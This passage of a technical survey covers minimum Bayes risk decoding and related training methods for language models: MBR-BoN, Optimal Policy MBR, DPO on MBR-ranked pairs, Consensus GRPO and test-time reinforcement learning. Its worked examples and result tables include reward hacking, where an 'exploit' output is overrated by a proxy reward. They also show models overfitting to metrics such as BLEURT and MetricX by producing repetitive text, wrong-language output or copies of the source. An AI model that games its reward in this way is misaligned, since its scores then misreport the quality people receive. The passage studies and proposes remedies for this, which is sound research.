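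Ichihara and colleagues derive the length rule from a distance, but they add the distance to the reward, whereas a closeness penalty subtracts it. Let μ be a distribution over the samples that gives each a probability proportional to 1/|y|. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities, so a policy that always returns y is at distance 1 − μ(y) from μ. Adding β times this distance to the reward gives the length rule, up to a constant and a rescaling of β. The rule thus rewards distance from a distribution that favours short texts. The reference policy also assigns higher probability to short texts, so the rule tends to favour strings that are less probable under the reference policy.

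The rule seems to work by correcting the proxies' tendency to underrate long responses. Among the five responses with the highest OASST reward, length had a correlation of 0.24 to 0.28 with the Eurus reward, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 among all responses. Choosing a longer response from the top few therefore tended to raise the Eurus score, and with OASST the rule had a win rate of at least 52% on every dataset. With SHP-Large, the correlation among the top five was slightly negative on AlpacaFarm and helpfulness, and the rule brought no gain on those datasets. With PairRM, the correlations were positive but the rule still brought no gain, which Ichihara and colleagues thought might be because the range of β was too narrow. The correlations don't show whether the proxies underrate long responses or Eurus, the gold model, overrates them.

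### Closeness or a second signal

These results weaken the claim that MBR-BoN works because it stays close to the reference policy. In most settings, a rule with no closeness term did equally well. However, length explains only part of the large gains on harmlessness.

The proxies were almost useless in those two settings. With SHP-Large as the proxy, a random response beat the best-of-N choice 52.7% of the time. MBR decoding, which ignores the reward, beat the best-of-N choice 57.4% of the time, and MBR-BoN beat it 62.2% of the time. The MBR score apparently carried information about quality that the proxy lacked. On this view, β sets the balance between two imperfect predictors of the gold reward: the proxy and the MBR score, which measures typicality.

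In the same 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues derive the best weights for a simple case, a question with one right and one wrong answer. Each scorer's margin is its score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. If the margins follow a joint normal distribution with means μ and covariance matrix Σ, the weighted sum picks the right answer most often when the weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. A second scorer helps more when its mistakes differ from those of the first. Two equally good scorers that each pick the right answer 84% of the time reach 92% together if their errors are independent, but only 88% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The analysis does not include distance from a reference policy.

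The closeness explanation rests on a more specific claim, that outputs unlikely under the reference policy are more prone to reward hacking. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) gives this intuition for its own regularised method. If this is true, the proxy's errors should grow with distance, and the MBR term should help mainly by excluding outlying responses that the proxy overrates. Under the two-signal account, the term would also help among ordinary responses. β should shrink as the proxy improves under both accounts, so the tuned values don't show which is right. A direct test would plot the proxy's error against the MBR score. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether the reward errors satisfy the conditions of their theory.

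The two accounts lead to different expectations about training. If the MBR score is only a second predictor of quality, a policy that optimises both scores may find outputs whose quality both overestimate. If the MBR score also keeps outputs close to a fixed set of samples, it would still limit how far they could move from those samples in the respects that the utility measures.

### Weighting the evidence by reward

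MBR-BoN uses the reward to judge the candidates. In Optimal Policy MBR, Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues use it to judge the evidence instead. They choose the output with the highest expected utility against samples from p*, the KL-penalised optimum for the reward. Nobody can sample from p* directly, so the program draws N outputs y₁, …, y_N from π0 and gives each a weight:

wᵢ = exp(R(yᵢ)/β) / Σⱼ exp(R(yⱼ)/β)

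The method returns the candidate y with the highest value of Σᵢ wᵢ u(y, yᵢ). If the samples come from a generator p other than the reference model π0, the exponent in wᵢ also includes log(π0(yᵢ)/p(yᵢ)) to correct for the difference. In the experiments, the generator and the reference were the same model, so this term was zero.

Here β is the weight of the KL penalty, so it acts in the opposite direction from the β in MBR-BoN. When β is very large, the weights are equal and the method is ordinary MBR decoding. When β is close to zero, all the weight goes to the sample with the highest reward. The method then returns that sample, as best-of-N would, because no other sample is more similar to it than it is to itself. For any fixed β, the weighted score converges to the exact MBR score under p* as N grows.

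At β = 0.2 in the running example, p* gives C a probability of 0.38, A1 0.31 and A2 0.16. C is the most probable output, but A1 wins with a score of 0.50 against C's 0.44 because it is similar to A2. Below β ≈ 0.19 the method returns C. At β = 0.1 C has 86% of the probability, which agreement between the paraphrases cannot outweigh. This is a weakness compared with MBR-BoN, because a mistaken reward in Optimal Policy MBR also distorts the probabilities used to compute the MBR score, whereas in MBR-BoN it raises C's total but leaves its MBR score at 0.145.

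With exact match on final answers, Optimal Policy MBR is a vote in which each sample has weight wᵢ. An older method weights each vote by the reward itself. If two solutions have rewards of 0.9 and 0.7, the first gets 1.3 times the weight of the second under the older method, and 7.4 times under Optimal Policy MBR at β = 0.1.

Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues tested Optimal Policy MBR on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with five models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Granite and Phi families. For the reward, they used process reward models, which rate each step of a solution, and averaged the ratings over the steps. They measured the share of problems solved, which does not depend on another reward model. Best-of-N was the stronger baseline for some models and the reward-weighted vote for others. Optimal Policy MBR matched or beat the stronger baseline in most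 cases, and its clearest gains were for the smaller Granite model with many samples.

Tuning explains part of this robustness. They chose β on 500 separate mathematics questions, and 0.1 suited most models. They chose 0.001 for the smallest Qwen model, whose reward model was much stronger than the generator. At that setting, a difference of 0.01 in reward changes a weight by a factor of about 22,000, so the method is practically best-of-N. Best-of-N was also by far the better baseline for that model, and Optimal Policy MBR came close to it.

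On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, exact match is a poor utility because correct programs can be written differently. The experiment used ROUGE instead, with a process reward model trained on mathematics. The method performed close to best-of-N, the best baseline, and did somewhat better for the smaller model at high sample counts. There was no separate development set for code.

An algorithm can also use the weights to decide when to stop sampling. If rewards cannot exceed 1, the sum of exp((R(yᵢ) − 1)/β) over the samples estimates how many of them count as draws from p*. The algorithm can keep sampling until this sum reaches a target, so it draws more samples for prompts where the rewards are low. With the larger Qwen model, one sample was enough for all but the hardest 15% of the MATH-500 problems. The stopping rule depends on the scale of the rewards as well as their ranking.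 On HumanEval, the mathematics reward model gave low scores to most programs, so the rule required far too many samples.

### Training on both scores

A developer can also train a policy on a weighted sum of the two scores. If the evidence for the MBR score stays frozen, r(y) + λs(y) is an ordinary reward, and the KL-penalised optimum is

π(y) ∝ π0(y) exp((r(y) + λs(y))/β)

Given many samples, MBR-BoN with weight λ on the MBR score approaches the limit of this policy as β goes to zero. The table shows the optimum in the running example for β = 0.1.

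| λ | A1 | A2 | B | C (exploit) | True reward | KL from π0 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.094 | 0.029 | 0.017 | 0.860 | 0.078 | 2.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.402 | 0.120 | 0.042 | 0.436 | 0.318 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.675 | 0.197 | 0.041 | 0.088 | 0.520 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.770 | 0.214 | 0.015 | 0.001 | 0.575 | 0.64 |

With λ = 1, C's share falls from 0.86 to about 0.09 and the true reward rises above the reference policy's 0.465. The trained policy already benefits from the MBR term at λ = 0.5, whereas the term does not change MBR-BoN's choice until λ reaches 0.94. The drift falls at first, because the policy no longer moves towards the exploit, then rises as the MBR term pulls it towards A1. In the limit of large λ, the policy always outputs A1, which puts it 1.20 nats from the reference.

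The exponential can be split into two factors:

π(y) ∝ [π0(y) exp(λs(y)/β)] exp(r(y)/β)

The bracket is the softened MBR policy, up to normalisation. Adding the MBR score to the reward is therefore equivalent to training on r alone with this policy as the reference in the KL penalty, and this reference already favours typical outputs. At β = 0.1 and λ = 1, it gives C a probability of about 0.001 instead of 0.05. The proxy reward still multiplies C's odds against A1 by exp(4) ≈ 55, but those odds start much lower.

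## Training a model on its own MBR scores

MBR decoding with 32 samples takes 32 generations and 1,024 comparisons for every answer. Fine-tuning can move this computation from inference to training by teaching the model to produce high-scoring outputs in a single pass. Researchers have trained models to imitate the MBR output or to prefer high-scoring outputs to low-scoring ones, and have used the MBR score as the reward in reinforcement learning.

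| Method | Evidence distribution | Role of the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Samples from a fixed teacher | Starting point only |
| Preference pairs | Samples from the model before each round of training | Starting point, and part of the DPO loss |
| Online reinforcement learning | Samples from the model as it trains | Starting point only, unless there is a KL penalty |

### Imitating the MBR output

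*MBR and QE Finetuning*, from a group at Google, proposed the simplest method, for neural translation. A teacher model generates 256 translations of each source sentence, and MBR decoding selects one, with BLEURT as the utility. A student model then trains on the selected translations as it would on human ones. The teacher can be a larger model or the student before training. In both cases the teacher doesn't change, so the samples used to compute the MBR scores stay fixed while the student trains.

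The loss contains no penalty for moving away from the reference policy, but the selection step limits how far the student can move. It can select an output only if that output is among the N samples, which happens with probability at most N times the output's probability under the teacher's sampler. A student that reproduced the distribution of selected outputs exactly would therefore never make an output more than N times as probable as the sampler does, and its KL divergence from the sampler would be at most log N, or 5.5 nats for N = 256. This holds for any selection rule, including one that uses MBR scores estimated from the same samples. The limits aren't guaranteed for a real student, which sees only one selected translation per sentence and has to generalise.

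For English to German, the Google group started with a model of 375 million parameters that scored 57.79 on COMET with beam search and 59.35 with MBR decoding. After fine-tuning on its own MBR outputs for about 30,000 sentences, the model scored 58.02 with beam search, keeping only 15% of the gain from MBR decoding. With 200,000 sentences of web text, it scored 59.94, higher than the original model with MBR decoding. Fine-tuning on the model's own beam search outputs lowered the score to 57.08, so the selection step is essential.

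A better teacher helped more than extra sentences. The student scored 63.51 when Google's PaLM-2 supplied the samples, compared with 60.95 when it was fine-tuned on the human translations of the smaller set. PaLM-2 had trained on those human translations, so the student benefited from them indirectly. MBR selection also beat selection by a quality-estimation metric, which gave 62.34, when PaLM-2 was the teacher, but quality estimation usually did at least as well when the student was its own teacher. The group suggests that a weak model's samples are too far from human translations to be useful for comparison. This fits the regret bound of Ichihara and colleagues, in which the distance between the model's distribution and the human one determines how much of the loss sampling can't remove.

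### Learning from ranked pairs

Imitation uses only the translation with the highest MBR score. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, also used lower-scoring translations. For each source sentence, they drew between 8 and 32 translations from the base model, ranked them by MBR score with BLEURT as the utility, and trained on pairs from the ranking with DPO. The base model was also the reference policy in the DPO loss.

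The pairs record which translation scored higher but not by how much. If the labels followed the Bradley-Terry rule, with the MBR score as the reward, DPO's optimum would be the softened MBR policy. In the running example, A1 would then beat its paraphrase A2 in only 50.1% of comparisons, because their scores differ by 0.005. Yang and colleagues instead always labelled the higher-scoring output as preferred, so the preference between A1 and A2 would appear as certain as the one between A1 and the exploit C.

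The choice of pairs affects translation quality. On a Chinese-English test, pairing the best translation with the worst gave BLEURT scores of 63.3 to 63.9, and adding the middle translation gave similar results. Pairing each translation with the next one in the ranking gave 60.4 to 62.5. The score of 60.4 came from sets of 32 candidates, where neighbours in the ranking are closest in quality.

With well-chosen pairs, a single decoding pass did as well as MBR decoding. For BLOOMZ-mt, a multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, average BLEURT over six test sets rose from 64.1 to 68.2 with beam search, the same as MBR decoding with 32 samples. COMET, which was not used in training, rose from 80.2 to 82.6, compared with 81.8 for MBR decoding. The method failed with a version of the model that had already been trained on human translations when it was tested on French to English, where COMET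 fell from 86.6 to 83.4. MBR decoding had barely raised COMET on that test set, and Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to the weak training signal.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to instruction following, with the judge model Prometheus as the utility. They first fine-tuned Llama-2 models on 3,000 conversations. In each of three rounds, they then took 3,000 new prompts, sampled 12 responses to each, and trained with DPO on the best and worst. Each round sampled from the model that the previous round had produced, so the evidence changed only between rounds. DPO normally uses each round's starting model as its reference policy, in which case the model can drift further from the original with every round.

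For comparison, they ran the same procedure with best-of-N pairs, where Prometheus graded each response without comparing it to another. The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Model | 7B, MBR pairs | 7B, best-of-N pairs | 13B, MBR pairs | 13B, best-of-N pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 5.2 | 5.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| After round 1 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 10.8 | 10.3 |
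| After round 2 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 13.9 | 11.2 |
| After round 3 | 8.9 | 6.4 | 15.3 | 12.8 |

MBR decoding with the original 7B and 13B models scored 10.0 and 13.6, and only the 13B model exceeded its score after training. On MT-Bench, three rounds of training on MBR pairs raised the 7B model from 5.43 to 6.14 and the 13B model from 5.85 to 6.75, with almost no improvement in the last round. Training on best-of-N pairs instead gave scores of 5.88 for the 7B model and 6.56 for the 13B model.

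Prometheus did better with another response to compare against, as it did in decoding. This doesn't show that MBR pairs are better than pairs from a good reward model. In a separate decoding test, best-of-N with the reward model Starling improved MT-Bench scores by 0.34 on average, slightly more than the 0.28 from MBR decoding with Prometheus.

Wu and colleagues also tried imitation, but after three rounds the 7B model scored only 6.5 on AlpacaEval, compared with 8.9 for DPO. The difference suggests that the model learned a good deal from the rejected responses with DPO. When ROUGE replaced the judge as the utility, DPO produced no substantial gain, and performance fell in the third round.

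### The MBR score as an online reward

The Google group had remarked that minimum risk training could use MBR scores in place of human translations. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation*, did something close to this with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that grades each output against others for the same prompt. Their method, Consensus GRPO, samples G outputs from the current policy and scores each one against the whole group:

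ŝ(yᵢ) = (1/G) Σⱼ u(yᵢ, yⱼ)

It then computes a group-relative advantage,

Aᵢ = (ŝ(yᵢ) − mean) / (standard deviation)

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the G scores. The update raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest, in proportion to Aᵢ and inversely to the output's length.

Suppose a group in the running example contains A1, A2, B and C. The paraphrases A1 and A2 each score 0.525, and B and C each score 0.325, so the advantages are +1 for the paraphrases and −1 for the others. If a second B replaces C, each B scores 0.55 and the paraphrases still score 0.525. The gap is now only 0.025 instead of 0.2, but each B gets an advantage of +1 and each paraphrase gets −1, because dividing by the standard deviation rescales both gaps to the same size. Dr. GRPO, a variant that Ichihara and colleagues also tested, omits this division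 and the division by length.

The experiments set the KL penalty to zero. The reference policy is then only the starting point for training, and the evidence distribution changes as the model changes.

### What the convergence result assumes

Ichihara and colleagues define the objective as the expected MBR score of the policy's own outputs, averaged over prompts:

L(θ) = E_x E_{y∼π}[s(y)]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. They prove that the expected GRPO update equals α∇L(θ) for some positive number α, so on average it points in the direction that increases the objective fastest. The proof concerns an idealised algorithm, which knows the exact score s(y) and treats a whole text as one action. All outputs have the same length, and there is no KL penalty or clipping (GRPO's usual cap on the size of an update). The group must contain at least two outputs. The remaining assumptions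 are:

- The gradient of L changes smoothly, at a rate no greater than a constant.
- The variance of the update is bounded.
- The policy that generates the samples can produce every output that the updated policy can.
- The reciprocal of the group's standard deviation is independent of the gradient's direction.

The group mean consists of 1/G of an output's own score plus a contribution from the other outputs. That contribution doesn't depend on the output itself, so subtracting it leaves the expected update unchanged. Subtracting the output's own share leaves (G − 1)/G of its score, so the expected update is the ordinary policy gradient multiplied by (G − 1)/G and by the scaling factors.

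Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that they assume independence for convenience, although the standard deviation comes from the same samples as the gradient. Dr. GRPO doesn't need this assumption. They also show that over T steps of size 1/√T, the average squared length of the gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Training therefore approaches a point where the gradient is zero, but the policy at that point may not be the best one.

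The proof also treats s(y) as a fixed reward, although the algorithm computes it from the changing policy. Because the evidence changes with the policy, L is the self-similarity S(π), the average utility between two of the policy's own outputs, and a change in the policy affects both outputs in each comparison. If the utility is symmetric, the two effects are equal, so the true gradient is twice the one in the proof and has the same direction. BLEURT is not guaranteed to be symmetric, and if it isn't, the part of the gradient that the update leaves out may point in a different direction.

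Even when the update direction is correct, training on self-similarity has different optima from training on frozen evidence. Self-similarity reaches its maximum of 1 whether a policy always outputs A1 or always outputs C. Against frozen samples from the reference policy, the first policy scores 0.570 and the second 0.145. Training from the reference policy would at first favour A1 and A2, which have the highest scores, but the objective does not rule out a policy that always outputs C.

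Estimating the scores from the group can fail when the group is very small. With two outputs and a symmetric utility that equals 1 when an output is compared with itself, both outputs always get the same score, so the model learns nothing, even though the theorem allows G = 2. Ichihara and colleagues used 32 outputs per prompt for translation and 16 for summarisation.

### Consensus GRPO in practice

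The translation experiments covered English to Japanese, Chinese and German, with BLEURT as the utility and COMET for evaluation. The table gives COMET scores from single training runs, averaged over the three languages.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.631 | 0.600 | 0.616 |
| GRPO with random rewards | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.638 |
| Fine-tuning on MBR outputs | 0.766 | 0.577 | 0.672 |
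| MBR decoding, 32 samples | 0.751 | 0.670 | 0.711 |
| GRPO with the model as its own judge | 0.706 | 0.721 | 0.714 |
| Consensus GRPO | 0.735 | 0.702 | 0.719 |
| Consensus Dr. GRPO | 0.754 | 0.741 | 0.748 |
| GRPO with human translations | 0.801 | 0.773 | 0.787 |

Consensus GRPO's average of 0.719 is barely above the 0.711 of MBR decoding, and with Llama it did worse than MBR decoding in Chinese and German. The Dr. GRPO version is more convincing. Imitation scored higher than that version for Llama in the detailed results, although Ichihara and colleagues describe the Dr. GRPO version as the best method for Llama among those that use no human translations. Imitation has a low average only because it made Mistral worse than the base model, and it isn't clear why imitation affected the two models so differently.

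The random-reward baseline measures how much GRPO changes a model when the reward contains no information. Nearly all of the baseline's gain came from Chinese, where Llama reached 0.720 with random rewards and 0.723 with Consensus GRPO. The consensus score therefore contributed almost nothing in that setting. In Japanese, random rewards lowered Llama's score from 0.530 to 0.516, while Consensus GRPO raised it to 0.759.

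Self-judging did nearly as well as consensus on average, but it was sensitive to the judging instructions. When Ichihara and colleagues replaced them with a published five-point scoring guide, the average fell from 0.714 to 0.456, well below the base model's. A consensus reward uses no judging instructions, although it does depend on the choice of utility.

Training with human translations reached 0.787 (last row of the table), which is 0.068 above Consensus GRPO and 0.039 above the Dr. GRPO version, both of which train without them.

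On single-sentence news summaries, Consensus GRPO raised Llama's ROUGE score from 0.362 to 0.410, while MBR decoding raised it only to 0.365. With Mistral, both methods raised the score from 0.231 to 0.247. Ichihara and colleagues suggest that training overcomes the limits of the base model's samples by making good outputs more common. On a Japanese test of social stereotypes, where the right answer is sometimes that the text doesn't give enough information, Consensus GRPO raised accuracy from 26.8% to 34.4% with Mistral and from 42.6% to 49.0% with Llama. MBR decoding reached 31.0% with Mistral and 48.0% with Llama. With 500 questions, the standard error is about two percentage points, so the gains over the base models are more certain than the gains over MBR decoding.

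### Cost, retained gains and diversity

With preference pairs or imitation, developers can compute all the scores before training, but this can still take a lot of computation. Scoring 256 candidates against each other for 200,000 sentences, as the Google group did, takes about 13 billion BLEURT comparisons. Wu and colleagues needed about 1.3 million judgements for three rounds, but a 7-billion-parameter model had to write an explanation for each judgement. Online training requires generating and scoring new samples as the policy changes. For summarisation on one GPU, Ichihara and colleagues report about 5 hours for training and evaluation, against 2 hours of MBR decoding for every 500 articles. Training therefore saves time overall after roughly 1,300 articles.

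The next table shows the improvement from each kind of training as a percentage of the improvement from MBR decoding with the same base model. The measures differ, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Training | Measure | Share of the decoding gain |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, English-German, 30,000 sentences | COMET | 15% |
| Imitation, English-German, 200,000 sentences | COMET | 138% |
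| Imitation, Llama-3 and Mistral | COMET | 112% and −33% |
| Preference pairs, BLOOMZ-mt | COMET | 148% |
| Preference pairs, Llama-2 7B and 13B | AlpacaEval | 77% and 132% |
| Consensus GRPO, Llama-3 and Mistral | COMET | 87% and 145% |
| Consensus Dr. GRPO, Llama-3 and Mistral | COMET | 102% and 201% |

Most of the methods can recover the whole gain, but imitation is the least reliable. Its results also depend on how the student generates text. The Google group used beam search for its figures. Greedy decoding came close to them, but random sampling did much worse. One model trained on its own MBR outputs scored 61.49 with beam search and 57.80 with sampling, compared with 63.62 and 58.92 when PaLM-2 was the teacher. Anyone who needs random samples, for example to offer users several alternatives, would lose much of the benefit.

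This gap is indirect evidence that imitation leaves a model with varied outputs. The selection limit, which doesn't apply to DPO or GRPO, also supports this. If every translation of a sentence has a probability below one in a million, perfect imitation with 256 samples can't raise any of them above about one in 4,000.

Online training seems to narrow the distribution. Ichihara and colleagues sampled repeatedly from successive versions of the Llama translation model during training. Average quality rose while the variance of the scores for each source sentence fell, mostly in the first half of training. Later samples also became more similar to the best translations from earlier versions. This suggests that the wordings were converging too, which the fall in score variance alone would not show, because different wordings can score equally well. The effect was weaker for summaries, which leave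 more room for different good answers.

Preference training had the different side effect of lengthening responses. The responses of Wu and colleagues' models grew longer with every round of training on MBR pairs, but only slightly longer with best-of-N pairs. The AlpacaEval win rates are corrected for length, but the MT-Bench scores aren't.

### Overfitting to the utility metric

A model that trains on BLEURT can raise its BLEURT score by translating better or by exploiting BLEURT's mistakes. Yang and colleagues give the clearest example of such exploitation. They fine-tuned BLOOMZ-mt with different values of β in the DPO loss and evaluated the resulting models on Chinese-English news.

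| β | BLEURT (training metric) | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60.3 | 77.0 | 16.4 |
| 0.1 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 64.8 | 73.5 | 11.8 |
| 0.5 | 64.0 | 76.1 | 14.3 |
| 0.7 | 63.3 | 77.7 | 16.4 |
| 0.9 | 61.8 | 77.9 | 17.6 |

β = 0.3 gives the best BLEURT score, but the resulting model scores worse than the base model on the other two metrics. Yang and colleagues noticed that small values of β led to repetitive output, which BLEURT evidently does not penalise heavily. They used 0.7 for most of their main results. Wu and colleagues used 0.1 for three rounds without reporting a similar breakdown, but their utility and training data differed.

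Human references don't prevent overfitting either. When Ichihara and colleagues used a reward based on human references to train Mistral to write summaries, BLEURT rose from 0.641 to 0.726 while ROUGE fell from 0.230 to 0.167. Consensus GRPO left BLEURT almost unchanged at 0.637 and raised ROUGE slightly. The consensus reward may have avoided the fall in ROUGE here because it was a weaker incentive.

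In the main translation results, gains on the training metric, BLEURT, did not exceed gains on COMET. Consensus GRPO nearly matched MBR decoding on average BLEURT score (0.700 against 0.702) and scored slightly higher on COMET. BLOOMZ-mt showed the same pattern after preference training. One possible reason is that decoding picks whichever sample BLEURT happens to overrate for a given sentence, whereas training over many sentences averages out these chance errors and retains only the systematic ones.

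COMET is not a fully independent check. *MBR and QE Finetuning* warns that BLEURT and the version of COMET in its tests were trained on the same human ratings, so they may share mistakes. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, cite a systematic study that found that selecting outputs with one metric can also distort the scores of related metrics and reduce their agreement with human judgement.

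Few human evaluations exist. The Google group had nine professional translators mark errors in the output of five systems. The weighted error score was 1.42 for the base model, 1.18 after fine-tuning on human translations, and 1.10 after further training on the model's own outputs, selected by quality estimation. COMET ranked the five systems in the same order. But the evaluation included no model trained on MBR outputs.

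Yang and colleagues did no human evaluation and rely on earlier studies in which people preferred the results of MBR decoding with BLEURT. In those studies, MBR decoding chose among the base model's own samples, but fine-tuning can produce outputs unlike those samples, as the repetitive outputs at β = 0.1 show. Ichihara and colleagues examined individual translations and found errors that many samples could easily share. For example, their model translated "3 minutes to go..." into Japanese as a statement that something takes three minutes to finish.

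The evidence is somewhat better for instruction following. GPT-4o graded the benchmarks instead of Prometheus, and its scores on a sample of responses had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with the MBR scores from Prometheus. The improvement is therefore unlikely to come from biases that the two judges share. Four volunteers also compared responses from the 13B model before and after training. They preferred the model trained on MBR pairs in 47% of 60 comparisons and the original in 10%. The figures for best-of-N pairs were 33% and 12%. Both kinds of training clearly helped, but 60 comparisons are too few to establish that MBR pairs are better.

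### Remedies

The simplest precaution is to choose β, and when to stop training, with a metric that the training doesn't use. In the β table, COMET or BLEU would have shown the problem at once. The Google group selected its models by BLEURT on development data, so the selection step can add to the overfitting. Yang and colleagues also suggest adding penalties to the utility for specific kinds of bad output.

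Liu and colleagues tried this approach on a translation reward. They trained models for 101 languages with GRPO, using MetricX for quality estimation. MetricX scores range from −25 to 0, where 0 is best. For one English sentence to be translated into Chinese, MetricX gave near-perfect scores to a Korean translation (−2.36) and an English paraphrase (−3.08). In some languages, models trained on such metrics learned simply to repeat the source.

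Their revised reward sets the score to −25 if a language detector finds the wrong language. Otherwise it is

r(x, y) = MetricX(x, y) + 20 · F1(x, y)

The F1 term measures how well the words of the source and the translation match. A program pairs source and translated words that have similar embeddings, then calculates the share of words in each text that it paired. F1 combines the two shares, so it falls if the translation adds or omits material.

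Each correction can create a new loophole. The matching term, for example, gives high scores to words copied straight from the source, and the language detector often missed translations that mixed two languages. Liu and colleagues therefore added another tool that masks passages in the wrong language before scoring. They also kept a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. The trained model clearly outperformed LLaMAX, a strong open multilingual model, across 1,414 language pairs.

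An MBR reward partly protects against these failures. A Korean output among 31 Chinese ones would usually score poorly because it resembles none of them. Frozen evidence keeps this protection throughout training, but evidence from the current policy provides it only while most of the samples are in Chinese. If the model drifts towards copying the source, the copies start to raise one another's scores.

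## When the model's own votes set the reward

In online training, the model generates both the output being scored and the outputs it is compared with. The MBR score therefore rewards whatever the model already tends to write, and each update changes that tendency. For questions with short final answers, the score is a vote, so the effect is easy to calculate.

### Two samples from one policy

When the evidence comes from the policy in training, the expected MBR score is the policy's self-similarity:

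S(π) = Σ_y Σ_{y'} π(y) π(y') u(y, y')

If u is symmetric, the derivative with respect to π(y) is

∂S/∂π(y) = Σ_{y'} π(y') u(y, y') + Σ_{y'} π(y') u(y', y) = 2s(y)

Consensus GRPO uses s(y) alone, which halves the gradient but keeps its direction. With a KL penalty, the algorithm halves only the reward's gradient, so it optimises S(π) − 2β KL(π‖π0), as though the developer had doubled the penalty weight.

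With exact match on final answers, the self-similarity is

S(π) = Σ_a π(a)²

which is the probability that two samples agree. Any answer given with certainty, right or wrong, brings it to its maximum of 1.

Suppose a model gives three answers to a question, with probabilities 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. Two samples agree with probability 0.365. If each update is a small KL-penalised step from the current policy, an answer gains probability only if its share is above 0.365. The first answer gains, but the second does not, because its share is slightly below that threshold. As the first answer's share grows, the probability of agreement rises, and the other answers fall further below it.

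### Frozen votes and fresh votes

With larger steps, the outcome depends heavily on where the votes and the reference come from. Here each step moves the policy to the exact optimum for the current scores, which multiplies every reference probability by exp(s/β) and normalises. The votes can come from the original policy (frozen) or the current one (fresh). The reference can stay at the original policy, or the developer can reset it to the current policy before each step. The table gives the leader's probability.

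| Votes | Reference | β | After step 1 | After step 2 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Fixed | 0.1 | 0.756 | 0.756 | 0.756 |
| Frozen | Reset | 0.1 | 0.756 | 0.902 | 1 |
| Fresh | Fixed | 0.1 | 0.756 | 0.996 | 0.9999 |
| Fresh | Reset | 0.1 | 0.756 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Fresh | Fixed | 1 | 0.488 | 0.501 | 0.509 |
| Fresh | Reset | 1 | 0.488 | 0.537 | 1 |

In the first step, the leading answer is ahead of the runner-up by 0.10, so its odds against the runner-up rise by a factor of exp(0.10/0.1) ≈ 2.7. If the votes are frozen and the reference is fixed, the odds don't change further. If the votes are taken again, the lead is now 0.54, and if the reference has also moved, the second step multiplies the odds by about 220. If the runner-up was the correct answer, the model's accuracy on this question falls from 35% to 22% after the first step and to about 0.1% after the second.

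If the reference policy stays fixed, no log-ratio to the original policy can exceed 1/β, because new votes change the scores but keep them between 0 and 1. But if the reference is updated at each step, the limits for the steps add up, and even at β = 1 the leading answer's probability passes 0.99 after ten steps.

The limit of 1/β constrains the policy only if β is large. At β = 0.1 the limit is 10 nats, but the leading answer needs only log(1/0.45) ≈ 0.80 nats to become certain. The penalty at that weight also can't undo a mistake, since a policy that has settled on the third answer keeps giving it a probability of 0.9998. At β = 1 the leading answer's probability can't exceed 0.69, and it settles near 0.51.

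A more general threshold, β = ½, applies for any number of answers when votes are exact-match and the reference is fixed. One step then multiplies the distance between any two policies by at most 1/(2β), so for β above ½ the steps converge to the same distribution from any starting point. With the exact gradient instead of half of it, the threshold would be 1, and the leading answer's probability at β = 1 would settle near 0.71.

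### Rewarding the winner instead of the share

The exact-match MBR score rewards an answer in proportion to its share of the vote, but the best-known method that uses the model's own votes, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), rewards only the most common answer. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a model on the test questions themselves, without the correct answers. The model writes many solutions to each question, and a program finds the most common final answer. Every solution with that answer earns a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0.

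This rule ignores the margin of victory. In the example, a vote with 64 samples picks the true leader about four times in five, and the difference in reward between the leader and the runner-up then grows from 0.10 to 1. If the vote always picked the true leader, the leader would reach 0.69 in one step at β = 1 with a fixed reference, the most the limit allows.

GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so the size of the difference matters less, but the two rules still give the runner-up different advantages. If a group's answers match the probabilities in the example, the winner rule gives the leader an advantage of +1.11 and each of the other two answers −0.90. Vote share gives the leader +0.91, the runner-up −0.16 and the third answer −1.76. If the runner-up is correct, its probability therefore falls much more slowly at first under vote share, but the answer still disappears eventually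 if nothing else intervenes.

Neither rule can improve on the vote when each question is treated in isolation. The leading answer's probability tends to 1, so average accuracy tends to the share of questions on which the correct answer led from the start. Yet Zuo and colleagues report that the trained model can exceed the starting model's majority-vote accuracy, and that it comes close to a model trained on the true answers to the same questions. Some learning must therefore carry over from one question to another, which is possible because the model uses the same parameters for all of them.

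Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, point to the scatter of wrong answers. If a wrong answer wins with 20% of the samples, the correct one has 15% and many other errors share the remaining 65%, the reward is still correct for that 65%, which should get 0. The correct solutions also get 0, so the benefit must come from discouraging habits of reasoning that the errors share with mistakes on other questions. This useful signal is much weaker when errors concentrate on one answer. In the running example, if the runner-up were correct, the reward would be right for only 20% of the samples.

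Other groups have rerun TTRL and found large gains. Mehrish and Vascon measured an average improvement of 20.4 percentage points across 42 combinations of model and test. Part of this gain probably comes from better answer formatting. The base version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 31.0% to 71.7% on the MATH-500 competition problems. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used versions that already follow instructions, partly to exclude this effect. The corresponding model rose only from 73.2% to 77.9%.

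### When the vote is right

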